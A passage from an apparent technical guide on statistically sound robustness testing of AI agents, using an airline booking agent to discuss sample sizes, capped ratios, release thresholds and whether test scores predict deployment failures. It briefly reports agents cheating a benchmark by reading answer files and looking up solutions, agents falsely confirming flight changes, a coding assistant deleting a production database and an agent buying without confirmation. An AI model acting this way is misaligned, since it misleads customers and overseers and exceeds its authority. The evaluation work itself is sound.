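Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted statistical models of this type to results from 22 benchmarks to measure how reliably each one ranks language models. Because most of the benchmarks in their main data set used only two or three harnesses, even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the ranking by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit exists because some language models do well in one harness and badly in another, and adding tasks can't average out that difference. The same limit applies to variants of a perturbation,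 since a thousand tasks that all use one new field name still test only that name.

Their data also rarely contained repeated runs of the same model, harness and task, so the researchers couldn't separate run-to-run randomness from effects specific to one combination of the three. A robustness test with a few repeats in each condition avoids this problem.

### Many comparisons and claims of no effect

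The airline's test list has 11 conditions. If none of them has an effect and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one comes out significant at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43 percent. Holm's procedure corrects for this. The tester sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/11, the second with 0.05/10, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that applies this correction to every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report. The library also offers the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of findings that are false and suits a first screening.

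In the computer-use study, the drop for Claude was significant on its own, but the study tested three models. Claude had a net loss of 20 tasks. Under McNemar's test, the drop would remain significant after Holm's correction only if fewer than 70 tasks changed status in total.

A non-significant result does not show that a change is harmless, because the test may have been too small to detect the harm. To claim "no effect", the tester has to choose in advance the largest loss or gain that wouldn't matter, say 5 points. An equivalence test then supports the claim only if the whole 90 percent interval lies between −5 and 5. In the example with 40 tasks, the interval for the rerun control is −5.5 to 4.5, so the test could not establish equivalence even between two sets of runs under identical conditions. It would need about 120 tasks to have an 80 percent chance of establishing equivalence.

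### Dividing a budget

Suppose the airline can afford 1,200 runs, half clean and half altered. With *T* tasks, *V* variants and *n* runs of each altered task, the variance of the estimated effect is roughly

$$\text{Var}(\hat D) \approx \frac{\tau^2}{T} + \frac{\nu^2}{V} + \frac{2w}{TVn}$$

Here τ is how much the true effect differs between tasks, ν is how much it differs between variants, and *w* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), the randomness of a single run. In the worked example, the variance in the control comes only from randomness between runs, which makes *w* about 0.09. Subtracting the control's variance from the variance for the renamed fields gives a τ of about 20 points. The table uses an assumed ν of 3 points.

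| Tasks | Variants | Runs of each altered task | Altered tasks to check | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 30 | 20 | ±11.1 points |
| 60 | 1 | 10 | 60 | ±8.5 |
| 60 | 5 | 2 | 300 | ±6.6 |
| 120 | 5 | 1 | 600 | ±5.6 |
| 600 | 1 | 1 | 600 | ±7.0 |

Every plan has the same number of runs, so the last term of the formula is the same for all of them, and the gains come from using more tasks and more variants. The plan with 120 tasks also includes five clean runs of each, enough for a rerun control. But someone has to check that 600 altered tasks are still valid, and if that costs more than the runs, 60 tasks with five variants may be the better choice. An airline that wants to estimate pass^k, or to know whether one important task has become less reliable, needs more repeats than this table suggests.

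*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) describes an experiment that ran 36 tasks 13 times for each model, producing 468 pairs per model. Because results on the same task resembled each other, the 468 pairs carried only as much information as 38 to 195 independent pairs, depending on the model and the outcome. The paper concludes that adding tasks, not repeats, would have increased the test's power.

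If a benchmark is too large to run in full, the tester can run part of it. In *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, She and Lin (2026) used past results to choose questions for testing a data-analysis agent. Running 200 of the 519 questions estimated the full score with an average error of about 1.0 point, compared with 1.8 points for a random selection. A robustness test needs more caution, because these methods use ordinary runs to estimate which questions are hard, and a perturbation may make different questions hard.

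Statistical models can also make up for a small number of repeats. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) modeled how success rates vary across tasks, and its estimates from five runs per task were close to those from 80.

### What zero failures allow one to say

For a double charge, the airline wants to see no failures at all. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is $(1-f)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

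$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Runs without a failure | The failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The approximation 3/*n* works well from about 20 runs. One failure in *n* runs raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

Only runs in which the failure could have happened count towards *n*. If the tester schedules a timeout in the update tool for 100 runs but the agent calls that tool in only 60 of them, *n* is 60. The runs must also cover the cases that the claim is about. Ten successful runs on each of 30 tasks make 300 runs but cover only 30 tasks, so the agent could still always fail on up to about 10 percent of similar requests.

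The same arithmetic applies after a fix. If an agent charged the customer twice in 20 percent of runs before the fix, eight runs in a row without a double charge would occur 17 percent of the time even if the fix did nothing. Fourteen such runs in a row would occur less than 5 percent of the time.

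## Reporting robustness alongside accuracy

After the runs, the airline's tester has a clean score, 11 altered scores and a count of double charges, and someone has to use these results to decide whether to release the agent. The choice of summary matters because two reasonable measures can rank the same agents in opposite orders.

### Measures that disagree

Let *C* be an agent's success rate under normal conditions and *P* its success rate under an altered condition. Suppose a change lowers agent A's success rate from 90 to 81 percent and agent B's from 50 to 47 percent.

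| Measure | Formula | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered-condition success | *P* | 81% | 47% | A |
| Absolute loss | *C* − *P* | 9 points | 3 points | B |
| Relative loss | (*C* − *P*)/*C* | 10% | 6% | B |
| Ratio capped at 1 | min(*P*/*C*, 1) | 0.90 | 0.94 | B |
| pass^3 under the change | *P*³, if all tasks are equally hard | 53% | 10% | A |

Even after the change, A correctly serves 34 more customers in every hundred than the other agent does. An airline choosing between the two should therefore look at success under the altered condition. The loss is more useful to an engineer deciding whether a condition is worth fixing.

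Absolute and relative loss can also rank models differently. In the Toolathlon results of Xu and colleagues, GLM-5.1 lost 5.3 points and Qwen3.8-Max lost 4.9, but these were 22 and 41 percent of their clean scores. The researchers divide by the clean score so that weak models don't look robust just because they have little to lose. This makes the figure noisier for those models, since one lucky or unlucky clean run can change a small denominator by a large proportion. Readers can calculate either loss if a report gives both *C* and *P*.

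The relative loss in pass^k depends on *k*, so it is hard to interpret without the value of *k*. If all tasks are equally hard, the loss is 1 − (*P*/*C*)^k, so A's 10 percent loss in single runs grows to 27 percent for three runs in a row.

When each task has several variants, the tester can average over them or take the worst. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) defines both measures. If the agent runs each of *V* variants once and succeeds on $c_t$ of them for task *t*, then over *T* tasks

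$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \frac{c_t}{V}, \qquad \text{worst case} = \frac{\text{number of tasks with } c_t = V}{T}$$

The worst case depends on how many variants the tester tries. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that a code-writing model's worst-case drop grew as the number of altered versions rose from one to ten, and recommends five as a compromise to limit the amount of testing. For an agent, some of this growth is due to chance. If an agent succeeds 90 percent of the time whatever the wording, one run of each of five variants gives a worst-case score of 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. The chance that five runs of the unaltered task all succeed is the same, so the fair comparison for a worst case over five variants is clean pass^5.

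Partial-credit scores can hide most of a loss in accuracy. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), damaging the data and statistical evidence lowered the accuracy of eight scientific agents by 34 to 53 points but their task-progress scores by less than 4. The agents kept working through the steps but reached wrong conclusions.

### Recovery, cost and severity

Recovery rate is the share of faults from which an agent recovers. *ReliabilityBench* reports it for two agent designs, ReAct, a plain loop of reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion, which adds a step for reflecting on failures. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81 percent) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67 percent), a gap that could easily be due to chance. ReAct made an average of 1.2 extra tool calls per fault, and Reflexion made 1.8. An agent that makes more calls meets more faults, so reports should give the number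 of faults alongside the rate.

The most useful cost figure is total spending divided by the number of correct results, because it includes money spent on failed runs. Reports should give it for each condition, since perturbations can make even successful runs more expensive, as they did for Hunyuan-3-High.

Severity is harder to reduce to a number. Rabanser and colleagues give each run with a rule violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to its worst violation, and compute

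$$\text{safety} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{weight} \mid \text{violation}]$$

Pan and colleagues propose the same product of frequency and severity as a simple measure of risk. But four minor violations in 100 runs give the same result as one severe violation, 0.99, and an airline would much prefer four untidy notes on a booking to one unauthorised cancellation. The weights are also debatable, because the instructions to the judging model class a score of 6 to 8, which covers exposure of personal data, as high severity, while the conversion to weights treats it as medium and counts it at half. Listing the worst failures with their counts avoids both problems.

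### What a cap does to a noisy ratio

Capping a ratio at 1 seems harmless, since an agent can hardly be more than perfectly robust. But measured ratios contain noise, and the cap removes only the errors that favour the agent. Suppose a change has no effect, so the true ratio is 1, and the measured ratio *X* varies around it in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Then

$$E[\min(X, 1)] = 1 - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 1 - 0.4\,\sigma$$

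The average capped ratio is 0.98 with σ = 0.05 and 0.96 with σ = 0.10. Adding conditions doesn't remove this bias, because every condition has it. The cap lowers the average more for an agent with a low clean score or few runs, because its ratio is noisier.

Robustness ranks on Princeton's leaderboard, which uses capped ratios, can be fragile. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page reports 20.5 percent accuracy on the 26 sound airline tasks and a robustness of 0.979. Princeton's *GPT-5.5* page reports 79.5 percent and 0.973. Haiku therefore ranks as slightly more robust, despite failing about four tasks in five. Both agents scored 1.000 for faults and for paraphrases, so the difference comes entirely from interface changes, where Haiku scored 0.938 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.919. These figures are consistent with 78 runs per condition, with successes falling from 16 to 15 for Haiku and from 62 to 57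 for GPT-5.5 when the interface changed. With those counts, one more failure by Haiku would have reversed the order.

The cap also hides edits that make a task easier. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how rewording affects language models, keeps the sign of every change, so an improvement appears as a negative drop. It also reports bootstrap intervals. Reporting an uncapped difference with an interval is better for agents too.

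### A reliability profile for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues' ICML 2026 paper is the fullest attempt so far to report robustness as one part of a wider profile. It computes a capped ratio for each of three conditions (injected faults, changed interfaces and paraphrased instructions) and averages them. If $P_j$ is the success rate under condition *j*,

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \min\!\left(\frac{P_j}{C},\ 1\right)$$

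The overall reliability score averages robustness, consistency (whether repeated runs agree) and predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results). It leaves out safety because averaging would hide rare catastrophes.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tasks were the 26 airline tasks and 165 from GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. Besides the five repeat runs and the 20 percent fault rate described earlier, their protocol calls for five paraphrases of each task, written by GPT-4o in the style of hurried users. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes scores for all 15 agents over the two benchmarks:

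| Robustness score | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Interface changes | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrases | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that models cope with technical failures yet have trouble with changes in wording. But the fault test was mild because the injector's own retries hid most faults. An agent making ten tool calls would see a failure in only about 19 percent of runs. The researchers acknowledge that their interface changes cover only a small part of what deployed agents encounter.

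The cap may also have hidden improvements. In Princeton's earlier table, *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, nine of the 13 agents have exactly 1.00 for interface changes. Nine exact ties between clean and altered scores would be surprising, so several of these agents probably did better after the change.

The paraphrase scores fell more on GAIA than on the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline's small set of tools limits the damage from a misreading, while a misread web question can send an agent on an entirely different search. Some paraphrases may also have changed the difficulty. One example in the paper is a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase names both France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital.

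### Does reliability need its own score?

The researchers' main argument for separate dimensions is that two agents with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. If an airline's agent fails on every group booking but nothing else, the airline can send group bookings to its staff. If the agent fails equally often but on different requests each day, the airline can't know in advance which requests to send to them.

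They answer two objections. The first is that a capable enough model will also be reliable, so a second score is redundant. They reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy, and that harder benchmarks keep models well short of it. The second is that some of these qualities aren't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool should give different answers each time. They reply that users can reweight or drop dimensions to suit the application.

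The tracker's figures support the first reply better for robustness than for overall reliability. Across the 15 agents, the rank correlation between overall reliability and accuracy is about 0.88, so the reliability score mostly repeats the accuracy ranking. For robustness the correlation is only about 0.5, though noise in the capped ratios would lower it even if robustness and accuracy were closely linked. As for the second reply, overall scores can't be compared between reports that choose their own weights, which is a good reason to report the components without a total.

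### ReliabilityBench and its surface

*ReliabilityBench*, by Gupta, takes the opposite approach and combines repetition, rewording and faults in one function:

$$R(k, \varepsilon, \lambda) = E_{\tau}\big[\text{pass}^k \text{ on task } \tau \text{ reworded at level } \varepsilon \,\big|\, \text{fault level } \lambda\big]$$

The idea is sound because a surface can show failures that separate scores can't. For example, an agent may cope with a rewording or a timeout alone but fail when it meets both.

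The experiment used 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o ran each task in both the ReAct and Reflexion designs, at three levels of rewording and two levels of faults. They ran each combination twice, which gives 480 runs per model. A separate comparison of fault types added 320 runs, for a total of 1,280.

In the headline result, Gemini's success rate falls from 96.9 percent with no rewording to 88.1 percent with medium rewording. These percentages match 155 and 141 successes in 160 runs, a loss of 14 successes, or 8.75 percentage points (9.0 percent in relative terms). Only pooling both fault levels gives 160 runs, so half of the runs behind the 96.9 percent score had faults switched on.

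Other figures are unreliable. A chart caption gives 96.88 percent as the pass^2 rate with no rewording and no faults, but that point has 40 pairs of runs, and no whole number of successes out of 40 gives 96.88 percent. The paper also states that faults lowered ReAct's score by 7.5 points and Reflexion's by 10.0. It reports the same drops for rewording (97.5 to 90.0 and 96.3 to 86.3), which suggests that the fault chart repeats the rewording results.

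The comparison of fault types points to much smaller effects:

| Faults injected | Successes in 80 runs |
|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 79 |
| Partial responses only | 78 |
| Mixed | 77 |
| Rate limits only | 75 |

Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm and that mixed faults may partly cancel each other out. However, the fault types with the best and worst results differ by four runs, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 21 percent of the time. The two-run difference between mixed faults and rate limits is therefore not evidence that faults cancel out.

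### What the volume under a surface means

Gupta also summarises each surface by its volume, which is the integral of *R* over ε and λ from 0 to 1 each and *k* from 1 to the largest number of repeats.

The reported volumes are 0.900 for ReAct and 0.875 for Reflexion. But the experiment tested ε and λ only up to 0.2, and *k* only up to 2. Over that region the integral can't exceed 0.2 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.04, so the published numbers must either be some kind of average rather than the integral or depend on values that nobody measured.

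Even on a complete surface, the axes would have no natural units. The rewording level ε adds up weights that the author assigned to different edits, so 0.2 is not necessarily twice as severe as 0.1. The fault level λ changes the kind of fault as well as the rate. At 0.1 the mix is timeouts, delays and empty responses, while at 0.2 it includes rate limits, changed data formats and stale data.

How an author scales the axis of perturbation strength can reverse a ranking of agents. Suppose agent A succeeds 95 percent of the time under light rewording and 60 percent under heavy rewording, while agent B scores 80 and 78 percent. If light and heavy rewording each take up half of the axis, A averages 77.5 percent and B 79. If the author relabels the same edits so that light rewording takes up three-quarters, A averages 86 percent and B 79.5, even though neither agent's behavior has changed.

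A volume is a weighted average whose weights depend implicitly on how the axes are labelled. If the weights were the shares of real requests that meet each condition, the volume would estimate success in use. Without those shares, a table of measured points is less misleading. Countable units also make an axis easier to interpret. Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *WorkflowPerturb*, alter 10, 30 or 50 percent of a workflow, so a reader knows what a step along the axis contains. They fixed these levels because a change in score alone does not show how badly a workflow has deteriorated.

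### Release thresholds

A simple release rule accepts a new version if its score is no more than a small margin below the old version's. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) reports simulations of this rule with a 3-point margin on the observed pass rate. With 20 to 200 test items, the rule released 29 to 42 percent of the versions that were worse than the baseline. A gate based on the estimated probability of a regression did better but still released 22 to 35 percent of them.

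It helps to have a third verdict besides pass and fail. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) passes a version if the confidence interval for its success rate lies above the threshold, fails it if the interval lies below, and otherwise treats the result as inconclusive. Under such a rule, 90 successes in 100 runs would be inconclusive against a threshold of 85 percent, because the interval runs from 83 to 94 percent.

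Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point regression takes about 100 runs per scenario, or 5,000 for a suite of 50 scenarios. At $5 to $15 per run, the suite would cost $25,000 to $75,000. The estimate of 100 runs fits a drop in success rate from 90 to 80 percent when the old rate is known exactly. If the tester has to measure both versions, each needs about 210 runs per scenario.

Thresholds also have to differ by type of failure. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) sets separate thresholds for each scenario, with three to five runs of every case, and requires every run to pass on rules about safety, authority and when to decline a request. Because it never relies on a total alone, good results on easy scenarios can't offset a broken rule elsewhere. A perfect record over three to five runs is weak evidence, so reports have to include the number of runs beside the result.

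A workable rule for the airline has three parts: no double charges or false confirmations, a minimum clean success rate, and a loss of at most 10 points in each condition. Limiting only the capped ratio would be a mistake, because agent B would pass at 0.94 while failing more than half its customers. How strict the limits should be depends on who checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone.

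### How a published suite can be gamed

A developer can improve any measure of loss by lowering the clean score. If a new system prompt lowers agent A's clean success from 90 to 81 percent and leaves its altered success at 81 percent, the loss falls to zero even though the agent serves nobody better. Fixed limits on *C* and *P* remove this incentive.

Developers can also tune the agent to the published changes. A harness that maps `departure_day` back to `date` would pass a public renaming test but fail on a new name. An agent may also find the answers. When the Princeton researchers audited their GAIA harness, they found that agents could read the correct answers in a task file, recognise the benchmark from its folder names, and look up solutions on websites that host copies of it. They closed all three routes.

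To limit such fitting, the tester can publish the kinds of change but keep the names, wordings and seeds private, draw new ones for each release, and hold back one type of fault entirely. A large gap between scores on the public and private variants suggests that someone has tuned the agent to the public ones. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that optimising for the scores can create false confidence, and they argue that good scores should be necessary for deployment but never sufficient.

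### A one-page report for the airline agent

The figures in the report below are invented, but its design comes from the earlier examples. Following Pan and colleagues, the report states what counts as a failure, the conditions covered and the evidence, and it expires when the model, the prompt or a tool changes.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Model snapshot of 3 November; harness 2.8; prompt 41; booking tools 5.2; airline task set 1.3 |
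| Scope | 40 requests to change a reservation, in English, with no staff checking the result |
| Success | Right flight, one correct charge, no other database change, no false statement to the customer |
| Runs | 5 per task and condition, in random order: 200 clean, 200 rerun control, 2,200 altered |
| Clean score | 168 of 200 (84.0%); all five runs succeeded on 22 of 40 tasks |
| Rerun control | 167 of 200; change −0.5 points (−6.6 to 5.6) |
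| Validity | Reviewers rejected and replaced 6 of 120 edited tasks; a second review of 40 found 1 invalid (2.5%; interval 0.4 to 12.9%). A reference solution succeeded in all 320 fault set-ups |
| Model cost per correct result | $0.37 clean; $0.63 in the dearest condition, a timeout followed by a read error |

The limit is a loss of 10 points. A condition passes if its whole interval is above −10 and fails if its whole interval is below −10.

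| Condition | Runs where the fault fired | Successes in 200 | Change in points (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rewording | – | 165 | −1.5 (−7.9 to 4.9) | Pass |
| Heavy rewording | – | 157 | −5.5 (−12.6 to 1.6) | Inconclusive |
| Renamed and reordered fields | – | 143 | −12.5 (−21.3 to −3.7) | Inconclusive |
| "Too many requests" on first search | 200 | 166 | −1.0 (−7.2 to 5.2) | Pass |
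| Slow first search | 200 | 167 | −0.5 (−6.5 to 5.5) | Pass |
| Read errors | 200 | 161 | −3.5 (−10.1 to 3.1) | Inconclusive |
| Timeout before the update | 184 | 152 | −8.0 (−15.5 to −0.5) | Inconclusive |
| Timeout after the update | 183 | 149 | −9.5 (−17.4 to −1.6) | Inconclusive |
| False success message | 185 | 118 | −25.0 (−35.2 to −14.8) | Fail |
| Timeout after the update, then a read error | 181 | 139 | −14.5 (−23.4 to −5.6) | Inconclusive |
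| Main update tool down, backup available | 186 | 147 | −10.5 (−18.9 to −2.1) | Inconclusive |

A separate table covers the worst failures. Its rates count only runs where the fault fired. Its intervals are somewhat too narrow because they are calculated as if the runs were independent.

| Worst failure | Count | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Told the customer that the flight had moved when it hadn't, after a false success message | 47 of 185 | 25% (20 to 32%) |
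| Double charge after a timeout and a read error | 11 of 181 | 6.1% (3.4 to 10.6%) |
| Double charge after a timeout alone | 6 of 183 | 3.3% (1.5 to 7.0%) |
| Double charge in clean and control runs | 0 of 400 | At most 0.7% |

The double charges and false confirmations block the release, regardless of the other verdicts. Resolving the seven inconclusive results requires more tasks, since 40 are too few to determine whether the 10-point limit is met. The first repairs to try are an idempotency key for the update tool and a rule that the agent rereads the reservation before it confirms a change.

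## Whether test results predict failures in deployment

A test can show that renamed fields cost the airline agent 12 points. To predict what happens to real customers, the airline has to rely on four further claims:

- The condition occurs in use.
- It makes the agent fail there.
- The loss in use is about as large as the loss in the test.
- Agents that rank higher in the test also fail less often in use.

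This list is ordered from the strongest evidence to the weakest. No published study appears to have compared agents' scores under perturbations or injected faults with their failure rates in production.

### What supports each claim

There is good evidence that many of the tested conditions occur in practice. Production logs record tool errors, and Zhou and colleagues tied their perturbations to bug reports or published studies. But evidence that a kind of error occurs doesn't establish details such as its timing or frequency. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026), who is not the Gupta who wrote ReliabilityBench, tested agents on a working installation of the development platform GitLab. GitLab documents permission refusals, rate limits and temporary overload. Gupta treats this as a reason to test those errors, but not as support for the timing or frequency used in the tests.

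There is less evidence that these conditions cause failures in deployment. Rabanser and colleagues list incidents such as a coding assistant that deleted a production database and an agent that bought something without the user's confirmation. Pan and colleagues, in their paper on reliability engineering, add a case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. Neither paper traces these incidents to a timeout, a renamed field or a similar condition. Such accounts rarely state how many requests the system handled, so Pan and colleagues use them to classify causes and do not calculate failure rates.

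Most fault studies were not designed to estimate how much performance agents would lose in deployment. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on computer networks, sets its fault rate above realistic levels by design. Gupta weights every condition equally and warns that the weights don't estimate how often incidents happen.

The claim that models will rank the same way in deployment as in tests has the least support. In AgentPerturb, models' rankings by loss barely agreed between two benchmarks, so there is little reason to expect either ranking to hold in deployment.

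### Offline scores and live results

Two studies compare other kinds of offline scores with live results. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) predicted how changes to a conversational assistant at Meta would affect user engagement. They computed every prediction before the A/B test, which gives different versions to random groups of users at the same time. A classifier scored each version's answers to 4,832 fixed cases, and a formula fitted to earlier experiments converted the score differences into predictions.

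The researchers then applied the formula unchanged to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. About 77 percent of the changes it predicted were confirmed, and it predicted 85 percent of the statistically significant changes. It never predicted the wrong direction, whereas the classifier's raw score did 31 times.

Most of this improvement came from knowing whether the new version used a more or less capable tier of model than the old one. When the tiers were the same, the formula's F1 score, which combines the two percentages above, was 66.7 percent, against 63.0 percent for the raw score, and the true difference could be zero. A robustness test should be compared with clean accuracy in a similar way, because clean accuracy may already predict most of what the test predicts.

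On the same set of comparisons, the formula had an F1 score of 72 percent, while five other evaluators used at Meta scored between 0 and 47 percent. An offline score can therefore seem reasonable but still be a poor predictor. Engagement is also a poor measure of success, since a customer who returns to fix a failed booking may look engaged.

Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, studied a customer-service agent for food delivery at Meituan, a setting closer to the airline's. They tested six successive versions of the agent on 559 simulated cases and compared each with GPT-5.4, which served other customers during the same period. The combined score is the average of the pass rate and the share of conversations without a confirmed error.

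| Version | Simulated cases passed | Conversations with a confirmed error | Combined score | Live satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.0% | 6.4% | 93.3 | −4.6 points |
| V1 | 93.1% | 4.4% | 94.4 | −8.0 |
| V2 | 94.6% | 4.7% | 94.9 | −4.9 |
| V3 | 95.3% | 4.5% | 95.4 | −3.1 |
| V4 | 95.2% | 4.1% | 95.5 | +0.3 |
| V5 | 94.1% | 2.0% | 96.1 | +1.7 |

The rank correlation with live satisfaction is 0.83 for the combined score but only 0.37 for the pass rate. Meituan released a version only if its combined score was at least as high as its predecessor's, so the scores could not fall over time. The 0.83 correlation therefore shows little more than that satisfaction also tended to improve over time.

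V1 did better than V0 on both offline measures but worse with customers. This may be due to chance, because the published *p*-values for other versions imply standard errors of about 2 points. Jiang and colleagues have also not measured how closely their simulated customers resemble real ones. Their simulation tests ordinary service cases rather than injected faults.

Other studies are related but do not test whether robustness results predict failures in deployment. She and Lin predicted a production agent's full benchmark score from part of the benchmark, but did not compare that score with users' results. *A/B Agent* (2026) reports correlations of up to 0.74 between a model's scores and live outcomes, but the model scored proposed business strategies, not the reliability of agents. *CogniLife* (2026) proposes, but has not yet run, an A/B test of input robustness that would measure whether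 better handling of pasted text produces more valid first messages.

### How teams evaluate agents in production

Many teams have no offline score to compare with live results. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed the developers of 20 agents, 14 in production and six in pilot use. Fifteen of the teams had no benchmark set (a collection of tasks with expected outputs) and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. The other five had built their own benchmarks, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

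The teams gave practical reasons. Regulated fields have little public data, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling examples. A voice-agent company found that its clients' tools and dialogue differed too much from one another for a standard benchmark. In insurance, the developers may learn about a mistake only when it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval.

In the study's survey, 74 percent of the 31 respondents who had deployed agents and answered the question about evaluation relied on people to check outputs. Human checking protects users but makes failures harder to study. If a member of staff corrects a wrong booking before it takes effect, the mistake may never appear in the incident log, even though a robustness test predicted it.

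The interviews give one example of a changed condition causing trouble in deployment. At least one team kept an old model running because newer models could break its agent's workflow.

The participants came largely from the researchers' professional networks, and the study ended in November 2025, so its percentages may not represent other teams or current practice.

### From test scores to expected success

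An airline that knows how often each condition occurs can turn its test results into a forecast. The weighted sum that gave the failure rate in use works for success too, with $w_s$ again as the share of requests that meet condition *s* and $p_s$ as the success rate under it:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_s w_s\,p_s, \qquad \sum_s w_s = 1$$

Suppose 78 percent of requests are normal, 20 percent involve a mild change such as unusual wording, and 2 percent meet a severe fault:

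| Condition | Share of requests | Success rate | Contribution to success | Loss compared with 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 78% | 95% | 74.1 points | 0 |
| Mild change | 20% | 85% | 17.0 | 2.0 points |
| Severe fault | 2% | 40% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| All requests | 100% | | 91.9 | 3.1 |

The expected success rate is 91.9 percent. The mild change lowers it more than the severe fault does because ten times as many customers encounter the mild change. Raising success under the mild change from 85 to 90 percent would increase the overall rate by one percentage point, as would raising success under the severe fault from 40 to 90 percent.

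The ranking of the two depends on how many requests each affects and how harmful each failure is. The severe fault would do more harm than the mild change if it affected more than about 3.6 percent of requests. It would also do more harm at its present share if each failure under it were twice as harmful as an ordinary failure. A double charge could easily be that much worse than a needless handover.

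Clean runs may be the largest source of sampling error in the forecast. With 200 independent runs per condition, the success rate under severe faults has a margin of error of about 7 points, but it has so little weight in the forecast that it adds only 0.14 points of uncertainty. The success rate on clean runs has a margin of only 3 points but adds 2.4 points of uncertainty because it has much more weight.

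### What breaks the formula

The calculation assumes that every request falls into exactly one condition. A customer who writes in slang may also encounter a timeout, so common combinations need their own rows and measured success rates.

The shares are often unknown, especially for faults such as false success messages that leave no error in the logs. If 3 percent of requests, all previously counted in the normal group, belong to conditions the airline never tested, the formula can give only a range. The tested conditions contribute 89.1 percentage points and the untested ones between 0 and 3, so expected success is between 89.1 and 92.1 percent.

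The shares also depend on the agent. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a test that injects faults with a fixed probability at each tool step, so longer tasks are more likely to encounter one. If 2 percent of calls fail independently, an agent that makes three calls per request encounters a failure in about 6 percent of requests, and one that makes ten calls does so in about 18 percent. In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, one harness encountered an average of 8.6 faults per run and another 1.8. The airline must therefore estimate the shares separately for each agent.

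Users also adapt to the agent. Customers may learn to write short, formal messages, or they may give up and phone the call centre, and either response changes the mix of requests the agent receives. Fixed test cases cannot reproduce this, because they come from conversations with other users or with an earlier version of the agent.

Finally, changes to the system, such as a new booking tool, can alter the shares as well as the success rates, so the airline has to estimate the shares again from recent logs when it repeats the tests.

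### Why fault studies disagree

Published results range from severe loss to near-perfect recovery. Iannillo and colleagues measured a 60 percent fall in task-completion scores. In Gupta's later experiments, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude completed every observed case from which recovery was possible. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found that agents gave correct answers in 46 percent of 2,100 runs with scheduled faults. These results describe different tests:

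| | Iannillo and colleagues | Gupta | Kaynar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 91% of the fault profile is permanent | Many brief faults, such as rate limits of one or five seconds | Three transient and six persistent types |
| Models behind the result | gpt-oss-20B and 120B | GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude | Two Llama models, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Solvability | Not checked, and often no tool worked | Result covers recoverable cases only | Every task has a designed alternative route |
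| Scoring | A model's mark out of 10 | Programs check the end state and required steps | A model compares the answer with the known one |

Much of the gap could arise because some faults make tasks impossible to solve. Faults that disable every tool make up about 73 percent of the profile used by Iannillo and colleagues. If every task needed a tool, an agent that recovered whenever possible would solve only about 27 percent of tasks under that profile. The same agent would score 100 percent on Gupta's recoverable cases. When Gupta revoked a permission partway through a task, none of the three older models tested completed the task under any recovery policy.

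Whether a fault is transient or permanent affects how often agents succeed, but not consistently. In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, agents answered correctly after 60 percent of timeouts, which are transient, and 6.6 percent of permission refusals, which are permanent. But they succeeded in 59 percent of runs where a resource was permanently missing, since a permanent fault does limited damage if the agent can find another source.

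On the same tests, Llama-3.1-8B answered 19 percent of the faulted runs correctly and DeepSeek-V4 answered 68 percent. Readers can therefore infer little about current models from a result on two small or older ones, or about a cheaper model that an airline might use from near-perfect recovery by two strong ones.

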